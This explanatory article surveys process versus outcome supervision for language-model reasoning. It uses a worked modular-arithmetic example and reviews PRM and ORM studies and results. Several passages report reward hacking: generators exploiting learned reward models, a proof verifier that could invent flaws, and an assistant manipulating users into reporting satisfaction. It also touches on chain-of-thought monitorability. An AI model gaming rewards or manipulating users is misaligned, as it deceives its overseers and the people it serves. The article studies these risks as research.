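# Process supervision and the measurement of intermediate steps in diagnosing language-model reasoning errors

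## Answers, steps and process variables

Process supervision trains machine-learning systems, mostly large language models, by giving feedback on each intermediate step of a solution. Outcome supervision, a simpler method, gives feedback only on the final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reported the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a task in ordinary language, grade-school word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) reported one on harder mathematics.

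Both kinds of feedback require a measurement. A person or a program has to establish that a step is sound before anyone can reward it, and that knowledge is also useful without training. An engineer who wants to know why a model got a sum wrong needs to locate the error, even if the model is never trained on it. The term "process supervision" often covers both measuring and rewarding steps, so readers have to check which took place in each experiment.

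### Traces and steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one and adds it to the input for the next position. Two runs on the same question can therefore end differently, and whatever the model writes before its answer becomes part of the input for that answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare this intermediate text to working memory because in the Transformer, the standard architecture, any sufficiently long series of dependent calculations has to pass through it.

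The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Researchers first got models to write traces with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". Newer reasoning models learn during training to write long traces without such a prompt. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained its models to put the trace between a pair of tags and the answer after them, so that a program can separate the two. A trace may be a valid derivation and still not match the computation that produced the answer.

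A step is a unit of a trace that someone can judge separately, and where one step ends and the next begins is largely a matter of convention. Uesato and colleagues treated each line as a step. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their model to write one step per line, only to make the steps easy to separate. The traces of current reasoning models are longer and messier. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of work splits them at every blank line, which is unreliable for a model that seldom writes blank lines. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) splits them into sentences.

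Dividing a reasoning trace more finely makes each piece more likely to contain a single kind of mental process, but it also produces more pieces. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) split traces at blank lines and labelled the pieces by the kind of mental process they contained; 82.2% contained exactly one kind. In a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead raised that share from 73.2% to 89.0%, and the average number of pieces per trace from about 112 to 182. An error reported "at step 40" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the trace was divided.

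### The manatee problem

Most traces are free-form prose, and judging them takes a person or another model. A case that a short program can check is an easier place to begin. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, which generates artificial word problems and records every quantity and dependency behind each one. All its arithmetic is modulo 23, which means subtracting 23 from any sum or product of 23 or more until the result is between 0 and 22. For example, 21 + 18 is 16.

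Here is one of the problems, reworded. The ileum is part of the intestine, and the quantities are not meant to be biologically realistic. Each manatee has 18 ilea. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

The walruses are irrelevant. The solver also has to work out two quantities that the problem doesn't state: the number of organs in one manatee (its ilea plus its salivary glands) and the number of organs in the marsh (the number of manatees times the organs in each). The table shows the generator's own solution beside two faulty traces, built from errors that Puduppully and colleagues use to illustrate their checking program.

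| Step | Quantity | Valid trace | Wrong-input trace | Slip trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ilea per manatee | w = 18 | w = 18 | w = 18 |
| 2 | Manatees per marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 | A = 3 + w = 21 | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| 3 | Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 | Q = A = 21 | Q = A = 21 |
| 4 | Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 16 | **m = A + w = 16** | m = Q + w = 16 |
| 5 | Organs per marsh | z = A × m = 14 | z = A × m = 14 | **z = 21 × 16 = 15** |
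| | Answer | 14 | 14 | 15 |

In the wrong-input trace, step 4 adds the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee, which is not a count of anything. The result is right only because A and Q both happen to be 21. If each manatee had one more salivary gland, Q would be 22 and the correct answer would be 12, but the faulty sum would still lead to 14. The slip trace has the right plan throughout but gets one multiplication wrong.

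Puduppully and colleagues' program applies four checks: that the trace defines every name before using it, that each step reads exactly the quantities the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic holds modulo 23, and that the trace ends with the requested quantity. The wrong-input trace fails the input check at step 4, and the slip trace fails the arithmetic check at step 5. A grader that compares only the answer with 14 passes the wrong-input trace and fails the slip trace, but does not show where the error in the slip trace is.

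### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, some procedure assigns each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's internal weights so that better-rewarded attempts become more likely. DeepSeek's procedure is a clear example. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A fixed rule checked each final answer (and whether the tags were in place), and the training algorithm then compared every attempt with its group:

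score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This score applies to the whole attempt. If the manatee traces were among the 16, training would reinforce the valid trace and the wrong-input trace equally, and it would discourage the slip trace's four sound steps as much as its bad one.

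This is outcome supervision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 if not. It defines a process reward as the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t scores step t given the question and the steps up to that point. A process reward can distinguish all three manatee traces, but somebody has to score each step.

Checking every step by hand is expensive, and outside a classroom there is often no answer key. Researchers therefore train reward models, which predict the judgement. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final-answer labels to predict whether a solution is correct. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels to predict whether each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, trained a PRM on the marks, and scored a whole solution by multiplying the PRM's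 probabilities for its steps. In an invented example where the PRM gives 0.95 to every sound step and 0.2 to the slip at step 5, the valid trace scores 0.77 and the slip trace 0.16.

It can be unclear whether a step that follows an error should be labeled correct. Step 5 of the wrong-input trace multiplies the right quantities correctly, but the value of one of them comes from an incorrect sum. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) records only the position of the first erroneous step, since correctness after that point may be ambiguous. Under this convention, the wrong-input trace is labeled 4, the slip trace 5, and the valid trace 6, which is one more than its number of steps and indicates no error.

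The literature uses these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that "outcome" and "process" supervision describe the data, while ORM and PRM describe the learned model, and that learning a PRM does not necessarily require step-by-step data. A more serious ambiguity is what a PRM predicts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, divide step labels into those for correctness and those for value. The value of a step is the probability that the model reaches the right answer from that point. It can be estimated by sampling many continuations of the partial solution, called rollouts, and calculating the fraction that reach the right answer. (In reinforcement learning, "rollout" can also mean a complete attempt from the question onward.) If 90 of 100 rollouts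 from the end of step 4 arrive at 14, the step value there is about 0.9.

A step's correctness and value can differ, as they probably would in the wrong-input trace. The fourth step is wrong but produces the right number, so a competent model continuing from it would usually finish with 14. A PRM trained on values might therefore score that step highly, while one trained on correctness should score it low.

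A process variable is any measured quantity that describes what happens between question and answer. Step value and the position of the first error are both process variables. There are many others, and some can be measured without judging whether a step is sound. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) had models give their current best answer after every step and recorded when the correct answer first appeared. Among traces that ended correctly, it appeared on average within the first third of the steps. Two traces with the same final answer can differ widely on a variable like this.

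### Judging, choosing and training

Judging a step does not by itself change the model that wrote the trace (the generator) or the answer the user receives. Both stay the same, for example, when a person or a PRM marks step 4 of the wrong-input trace as faulty.

A judgement can also help choose among solutions. In best-of-N, the generator writes N solutions, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Given all three manatee traces, a good PRM would pick the valid one, while checking only the answers would leave a tie between the valid trace and the wrong-input trace. This selection changes the output the user gets but not the generator, which would still write the same faulty traces.

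Training the generator on the judgement alters its future traces. "Supervising chain-of-thought text" properly refers only to using feedback computed on the text of a trace to update the weights of the model that wrote it.

In the best-known experiment in process supervision, Lightman and colleagues kept one fixed generator at each model scale and did not try to improve it with reinforcement learning. They used human step labels to train a reward model, which they tested with best-of-N selection. Their results are evidence about how well the reward model judges and chooses solutions, but further evidence is needed to say what would happen if its scores were used as a reward. Liu and colleagues report that, in the studies they survey, process reward models (PRMs) are often better than outcome reward models (ORMs) at choosing among solutions, but the advantage of PRMs in reinforcement learning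 is less clear.

Selecting reasoning steps can easily become a way of training a model. In one procedure used by Uesato and colleagues, the generator produced 96 candidates for the next step, a PRM selected the best, and this was repeated until the solution was complete. That alone would be a search method, but they then fine-tuned the generator on the selected solutions. This supervised its reasoning text, although no one had specified an explicit reward for it.

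Training can also supervise the text of a trace without judging any step. R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, was rewarded only for its answer and its tags, so the content of its trace mattered only through its effect on the answer. Its traces mixed English and Chinese, and for the later R1 model DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. That reward does not depend on whether the mathematics is right, but it puts direct pressure on the reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues warn that such pressure might make traces less faithful to how a model reaches its decisions, and Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, refer to current practices that shield traces from it. Reading and scoring a trace does not exert this pressure as long as the scores are not used in training.

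### Four combinations of answer and steps

Answers and steps can each be good or bad, which gives four cases.

| | All steps sound | At least one faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Valid trace (14) | Wrong-input trace (14): a flawed positive |
| **Wrong answer** | Possible only if the check of the steps is incomplete, or the answer is misread | Slip trace (15) |

Grading by answer merges the two cells in each row. This loses the most information in the top row, where answers are correct, because a wrong answer at least shows that something failed. Uesato and colleagues therefore defined trace error as the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. This measure excludes solutions with wrong answers, so a model can have a low trace error and still fail most problems. On the hardest problems in the iGSM study, flawed positives made up 31.6% of the right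 answers.

Puduppully and colleagues found wrong answers with valid traces (the bottom-left cell), although sound steps should lead to a right answer. Their program checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. In one trace, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones of a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones of a crocodile. The trace included every prescribed quantity and every product was correct, but the answer was 22 instead of 20. All 20 wrong answers with valid traces among their fifteen-operation problems came from combining the right quantities in the wrong way.

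"Sound" in the table thus means sound according to some check, and a lenient check can miss an error in the top row too. If the last step of the manatee problem added A and m instead of multiplying them, it would get 37, which is 14 modulo 23. The trace would pass all four checks and the comparison with the answer, despite using the wrong operation.

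## What experiments on rewarding intermediate steps found

In their 2022 comparison, Uesato and colleagues had people judge the steps. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with written solutions and whole-number answers, and the generator was a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained on 7,118 problems and tested on 1,319. They measured how often the final answer was wrong for every method, and also measured trace error for ten of the methods.

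### Grade-school problems

The most process-based method trained the generator to imitate the written solutions in the dataset. The most outcome-based method started from a prompt with five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the right final answer, then repeated the cycle. Apart from the five examples, this method used no human-written reasoning. All the reinforcement learning in the study used this cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning, but in some variants the researchers selected solutions with an ORM or a PRM instead of the answer key.

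To produce labels for the PRM, human annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a solution by the model. They marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. That step and all later ones counted as incorrect, and all earlier steps as correct. After the researchers removed the work of unreliable annotators, 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels remained.

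At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the system chose the most common answer (majority voting). With a reward model, it weighted each solution's vote by its score and returned the highest-scoring solution that had the winning answer.

| Generator started from | Then trained on | Choice at test time | Wrong answers (%) | Trace error (%) and rater range |
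|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right answers | Majority | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | – | Majority | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Human solutions | Right answers | Majority | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Five examples | Right answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | – | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | – | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions | Right answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
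| Five examples | ORM's choices | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | ORM's choices | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions | PRM's choices | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

Outcome-based and process-based supervision produced similar final-answer error rates, at 23.5% and 22.3% without a reward model and 16.6% and 14.8% with an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM). The outcome-based method needed only one to four tokens of human input per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

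The generators differed in the accuracy of their steps. Without a reward model, trace error was 19.8% for the outcome-based generator and 11.4% for the one that imitated human solutions. In their summary, Uesato and colleagues compare 12.4%, the best result from reinforcement learning directly on final answers, with 3.8% for their best process-based method. But the 12.4% applies only to the generator that started from five examples. A generator that first imitated human solutions and then trained on right answers reached 3.7% with the help of an ORM. Rewarding answers therefore did little visible harm to a model that had already learned to write sound steps.

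These trace error rates are all uncertain because each is based on 200 solutions and the raters often disagreed. The main figure in the table averages over raters. The low end of the range counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found an error, and the high end counts it if either did. For the model with a 12.4% trace error rate, both raters saw a flaw in about 2% of the solutions, and at least one did in about 23%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34 on whether a full trace was correct. It was 0.915 when raters looked for the first error in training solutions. The researchers think agreement was lower on full traces because an error on the way to a right answer can be subtle, whereas a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear mistake.

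Some of the marked errors were not really errors. Of five randomly chosen flawed positives that the paper prints, one was marked wrong because of a blank line, and the researchers themselves would have marked it correct. Another marked step computes 60 × $0.10 and contains at most a rounding artefact. The direction of the difference in trace error is more certain than its size, because the outcome-based generator has the higher trace error under both counting rules (2.1% against 0.5%, and 22.8% against 7.1%, in the researchers' main contrast).

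The study also directly tested rewarding steps, as shown in the last two rows of the table. Training on the PRM's choices gave 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% trace error, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% for training on the ORM's choices. Human step labels thus brought no measurable benefit over a reward model trained only on final-answer labels.

### An outcome model that tracked the steps

One reason for this tie is that the ORM had in effect learned to judge steps. In training, every step was labeled by whether the whole solution reached the right answer. In the slip trace of the manatee problem, for example, all five steps would be labeled "incorrect", although the first four are correct. Yet Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77%.

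Shared steps partly explain this result. The first four steps of the slip trace and the valid trace are identical, so an ORM trained on both would be trained on the same text labelled once as "correct" and once as "incorrect". No predictor can match both labels. If most solutions that begin this way succeed, the best guess is "correct", which is also how a human would label those steps.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the ORM also agreed better with the human labels on the last step alone. At that point no later steps are left to predict, and the two labels differ only when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's. The table supports this explanation. Using an ORM to choose among solutions cut trace error from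 11.4% to 4.4%, even though trace error covers only solutions with right answers, which a model that checked only answers could not tell apart.

A reward model trained on outcomes (an ORM) can give a generator something close to step feedback. When Uesato and colleagues trained the five-example generator on the ORM's choices instead of on right answers, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* examines theoretically how far final results can replace step labels in general. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from arithmetic, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, a bad step may improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

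### Competition problems and PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues moved to harder problems and collected far more labels. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition-style problems, and fine-tuned their large models from GPT-4. Human labellers went through the generator's solutions step by step and stopped at the first incorrect step. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. It includes 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, so the researchers tested on the remaining 500.

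Labelling steps only up to the first error kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of label then show that every step of a correct solution is fine and that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only where the first mistake is. Labelling later steps would have given process supervision a larger advantage. It would also have taken more work, whereas a labeller without an answer key must find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

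The researchers gave labellers solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, rather than a random sample. Most wrong solutions contain an obvious blunder, and marking it teaches a reward model little. In the solutions they chose, the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step. They retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the procedure over ten rounds. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

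For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems, and a reward model picked one solution per problem. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. Its picks had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting, which needs no reward model. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions per problem.

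The PRM also beat the ORM on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions per question. The PRM selected a correct answer for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the ORM did worse than majority voting, which suggests that its training carried over poorly.

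The large-scale result does not show why the PRM performed better, because the two reward models learned from different data. The ORM's training set was more than ten times as large and contained 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, while the PRM's solutions were deliberately selected to include convincing wrong ones. Final-answer grading had also labeled solutions in the ORM's data as correct when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

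Lightman and colleagues separated these factors in a smaller experiment. They used models pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute and let the large PRM play the part of the human labeller. For each set of sampled solutions, they trained three reward models that differed only in their labels:

- a PRM, with the large PRM's verdict on each step
- an ORM, with the large PRM's verdict on the solution as a whole
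- an ORM, with the result of checking the final answer

The small PRM beat both ORMs at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The ORM trained on the large PRM's verdicts was clearly better than the one trained on final answers. The gap between the two ORMs reflects the harm done by counting solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The PRM's remaining lead reflects the value of knowing where the error is, and that lead is the cleanest evidence in either study that step labels make better judges. The experiment's main weakness is that the large PRM stood in for human labelers, so its mistakes went into the labels.

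The researchers used the same setup to measure how much it helped to select convincing wrong solutions for labelling. They scored 1,000 solutions per problem with a small reward model, then drew 80% of the training set from the most convincing wrong solutions and 20% from the most convincing of the rest. They estimated from the slopes of the fitted lines that this active learning was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling at random. The model trained on the largest actively selected set performed slightly below the trend, perhaps because that set used up a fifth of the available pool. Retraining the selecting model during the process, as in the collection of PRM800K, was unstable and brought no improvement in this experiment.

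Lightman and colleagues did not train their generator with reinforcement learning, so none of these numbers measures an improvement in the generator itself. The 78.2% is its accuracy when it writes 1,860 attempts per problem and a good verifier picks one.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The GSM8K study found that outcome and process supervision lead to similar answer accuracy, while the MATH study found a clear advantage for process supervision. However, their headline results compare different things. The GSM8K figures, 23.5% and 22.3%, are for two generators, one trained on right answers and one on human solutions. The MATH figures, 72.4% and 78.2%, are for two reward models that judge the same generator. The GSM8K comparison closest to the MATH one uses an ORM or a PRM to choose among solutions from the generator trained on human solutions. The ORM's choices gave 14.8% wrong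 answers and the PRM's gave 14.1%, a difference of about nine problems out of 1,319.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the remaining contrast to the amount of supervision, since they had about 80 times as many step labels as the GSM8K study. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision gave similar results, and process supervision did better once both had plenty of data. The GSM8K study fits the first case well. Its ORM learned from 96 solutions per training problem, while its PRM learned from 1,560 solutions in all and started from the ORM's weights, so training had little opportunity to make the PRM's judgments differ from the ORM's.

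The difficulty of the problems may matter too, though neither study isolated it. On a hard problem most solutions contain an error somewhere, so the bare label "incorrect" carries little information, and a reward model has to work out for itself where things went wrong. On GSM8K the ORM had largely managed that. (The later paper also remarks that process supervision had matched outcome supervision on GSM8K "with less data". By the count of Uesato and colleagues, outcome supervision was the cheaper of the two.)

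Lightman and colleagues graded the selected solutions by their final answers, so they do not report how many of the 391 successes were flawed positives. Uesato and colleagues did examine the steps behind correct answers, but they used easy problems and had few labels and noisy ratings. Neither group determined whether using a strong PRM's scores as the reward would improve a strong generator.

### The turn to outcome rewards

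The developers of the first openly documented reasoning models mostly decided not to reward intermediate steps. At the end of 2024, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* recommended checking answers by fixed rules wherever possible, such as comparing a boxed number or running a program against test cases, because such checks are hard to manipulate. *DeepSeek-R1* later went further and excluded all learned reward models, both ORMs and PRMs, from its reasoning training.

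In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek reports three difficulties with using process reward models (PRMs). First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, once a learned PRM supplies the reward, the generator finds ways to score well without reasoning well (reward hacking), and retraining the PRM to keep up takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek still considers PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but judges their advantage in large-scale reinforcement learning too small for the overhead. These conclusions come from engineering experience, not a controlled comparison, and DeepSeek adds that its failures do not show the approach to be unworkable.

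DeepSeek also found reward hacking to be a risk outside mathematics. For general requests, where no rule can check the answer, it used learned reward models of human preference. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to hacking.

Rewarding answers worked very well as measured by answer accuracy. During R1-Zero's training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) credits this success with making rule-based rewards prominent.

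Stronger generators also reduced the need for external PRMs at test time. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) reports that PRMs gave little or no benefit when choosing among solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another model trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes did worse than majority voting. In 2023 a PRM had beaten majority voting by almost nine percentage points. A PRM helps only if it detects mistakes that the generator does not already avoid or correct, so its value depends on the generator.

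*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model for coding and agent tasks, describes reasoning training that still relied on outcome rewards. In mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools, judge models or evaluation systems gave each outcome a binary score. The developers took errors in individual steps into account when they fine-tuned the model on recorded agent sessions. They kept the erroneous passages in the text but excluded them from the training objective, so the model could learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. This is process supervision in the broad sense, because the training signal depends on which steps were wrong, but it does not use step rewards.

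Rewarding final answers is of limited use for training models to write mathematical proofs, because a proof often has no final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, so they rewarded the reasoning as a whole. Mathematicians graded sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The researchers trained a verifier model to predict these grades, then used its grades as the main reward for a model that writes proofs.

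Shao and colleagues trained a proof verifier using a method between outcome supervision and process supervision. The verifier lists the problems in a proof and grades it, but receives a single reward for the whole proof, without any step labels. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, they trained another model to check whether the listed problems were real. After they added this model's feedback to the verifier's reward, the average quality score it gave the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed equally accurate.

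The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work. Its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to an accurate and well-founded self-assessment, so the model received a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it. Human experts judged that the final model, using a large search at test time, solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. DeepSeek's two training methods fit this advice, although proof grading is a much coarser form of process feedback than step labels.

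### Step rewards in a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) directly compared the two rewards in reinforcement learning. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can compute. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with the same group-based algorithm that DeepSeek used. The outcome reward was the usual 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The process reward was the proportion of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Three more runs mixed the two rewards.

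| Reward | Right answers on 1,319 problems (%) | Valid traces on 45 problems | Average deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 0.40 | 3.64 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3 | – | – |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4 | – | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 0.60 | 3.49 |
| Process only | 63.7 | 0.22 | 6.49 |

The process reward scored ten percentage points higher on answers, a measure on which Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference. That gap is too large to come from the choice of test problems, but chance in training could explain part of it, because Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once and report no variation between runs. They call the gap indicative and not statistically confirmed. The same caution applies to the odd result that a little process reward did worse than none (49.3%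 against 53.8%), which they interpret as a conflict between the two signals.

In the paper's detailed results, process-only training had the lowest share of valid traces, the lowest share of steps matching the reference and the largest deviation in length. This contradicts the claim in the abstract that process-only training produced more valid steps and a chain length closer to the reference. The process-only traces were long, sometimes repeated steps and often contradicted themselves. The shares of valid traces come from a sample of 45 problems, so 0.22 and 0.40 correspond to 10 and 18 traces. A difference of eight traces is weak evidence that a process reward makes reasoning worse, and no evidence that it makes reasoning better.

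The design of the reward may explain this. A program compared the model's numbers with those in the reference solution, so a step could earn credit without following from the step before it, and a valid solution that used a different method could earn none. The final calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so the process reward partly rewarded the answer too. This reward may have helped mainly by giving partial credit to a weak model that rarely got everything right.

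Some of the improvement over the untrained model may come simply from writing out steps, because Palandye and colleagues tested the untrained model in a setting where it answered directly. *Sailing by the Stars* also cites a finding that random or incorrect rewards can work about as well as correct ones for some models, such as the related Qwen2.5-Math. The comparison had no random-reward condition to rule this out.

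Other research in 2026 combined outcome and process rewards on the assumption that each makes up for a weakness of the other. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable but sparse, and process rewards as dense but vulnerable to bias and hacking because a learned model produces them. Posterior GRPO, a method for code generation, adds a reward for good reasoning only if the final program is correct, according to the review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). This removes one incentive to produce reasoning that scores well without solving the problem.

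How step scores are combined into a reward also matters. If they are added, many good steps can outweigh a faulty one. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method that bases credit on the minimum score instead, so high scores on other steps cannot make up for an error. Similarly, Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions by the product of their step probabilities, so one low probability lowered the whole solution's score.

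Process rewards can change how a model solves problems as well as its accuracy. *PAPO* (2026) compared two trained models on olympiad problems that both had solved. The model trained with a process reward explicitly checked its answer in 47.7% of its solutions, for instance by substituting it into the original equation, compared with 22.7% for the model trained on outcomes. Responses with such a check had received higher process scores during training, so the reward would be expected to increase checking. Because both models were right on these problems, the comparison does not show whether the checks catch errors.

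### Where process rewards are used in late 2026

Much of the new work on process rewards concerns agents, models that carry out a task through many actions, such as searching the web, editing files or operating an app. *TRACE* (2026) and *My FAULT* (2026) both describe a reward for the final result as the usual practice for agents too. Under DeepSeek's group formula, all the actions in an attempt share one score, so useful actions and mistakes are scored alike, even in a task with dozens of actions. If all 16 attempts fail, each reward equals the group average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

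One of the two main ways researchers obtain a finer signal is to extract it from outcomes. GiGPO finds identical states that several attempts reached and compares how well each attempt went from there. *AdaStep* (2026) points out that such comparisons rest on few samples and depend on what happened later, so it gives each comparison an adaptive weight and keeps the score for the whole attempt. Outcome-based comparisons still provide no signal when every attempt fails.

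The alternative is to judge the action directly. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) adds probabilities from a general-purpose decision model, which it does not train for this use, to the outcome-based score as credit for each step. *My FAULT* has the agent diagnose its own failures, verifies the diagnoses and limits how much credit they can shift, while the final result remains the trusted signal. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) expresses the agent's workflow in Lean, a language whose formal statements a computer can check, and derives rewards at several levels from the checks. It reports better results than the leading model of comparable size on software and terminal tasks, but calls reliable process rewards for long agent traces an open problem.

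Step rewards have also reached product development. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces. The electronics company Xiaomi trained it partly by rewarding single responses. Each response goes through a series of checks, starting with necessary conditions that take little computation to test and moving on to checks that take more. The first failed check determines the reward, which can take only three values, unlike the finely graded scores of a learned PRM.

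Where steps can't be checked easily, developers still train PRMs for particular tasks. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains one for writing software tests that reveal a bug, on the grounds that existing PRMs mainly cover mathematics and general reasoning. On steps that humans had verified, its PRM was right 77.1% of the time, and an error rate of nearly a quarter is a lot of noise for a training signal.

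In mathematics, PRM800K is still used as training data three years after its release. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for written proofs on step labels and compares it with one trained on PRM800K, among others. Newer datasets increasingly get their step labels from programs or models instead of people.

PRMs also still guide searches by choosing which partial solutions to extend, a use DeepSeek had endorsed. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses how this goes wrong even without any training. The highest of many noisy scores is often an overestimate, so the search can commit to a dead end when a workable partial solution is available. The paper's remedy is to keep every partial solution that would remain competitive if the scores were somewhat off. This improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average, without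 changing the generator or the PRM.

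## Correct answers reached by faulty steps

Most of the reinforcement learning described so far rewards right answers, and how much this harms reasoning depends on how often faulty solutions reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues estimated how often this happens on easy problems, using raters who often disagreed. For the artificial word problems of iGSM, the source of the manatee example, a program can check every step of a solution and so can count these cases exactly.

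### Counting invalid traces with a program

Puduppully and colleagues trained small language models (124 million parameters) from scratch on iGSM problems of up to 15 operations, compared with five in the manatee problem. Every training trace was valid and free of unnecessary steps. The researchers then gave the models 4,096 new problems at each of several difficulty levels, some well beyond the training range, and applied the four checks to their solutions, covering names, inputs, arithmetic and the requested quantity.

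| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | All invalid traces | Invalid traces that reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 49 | 41% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 810 | 32% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 2,361 | 32% |

The last column, calculated from the study's counts, helps explain the rise from 0.5% to 31.6%. At each problem length from 20 to 23 operations, about a third of invalid traces ended in the right answer. As problems got harder, the model wrote more invalid traces and fewer valid ones, so invalid traces made up a larger share of its right answers. The same should hold on other tasks, which makes a right answer weakest as evidence of valid reasoning near the limit of what a model can do.

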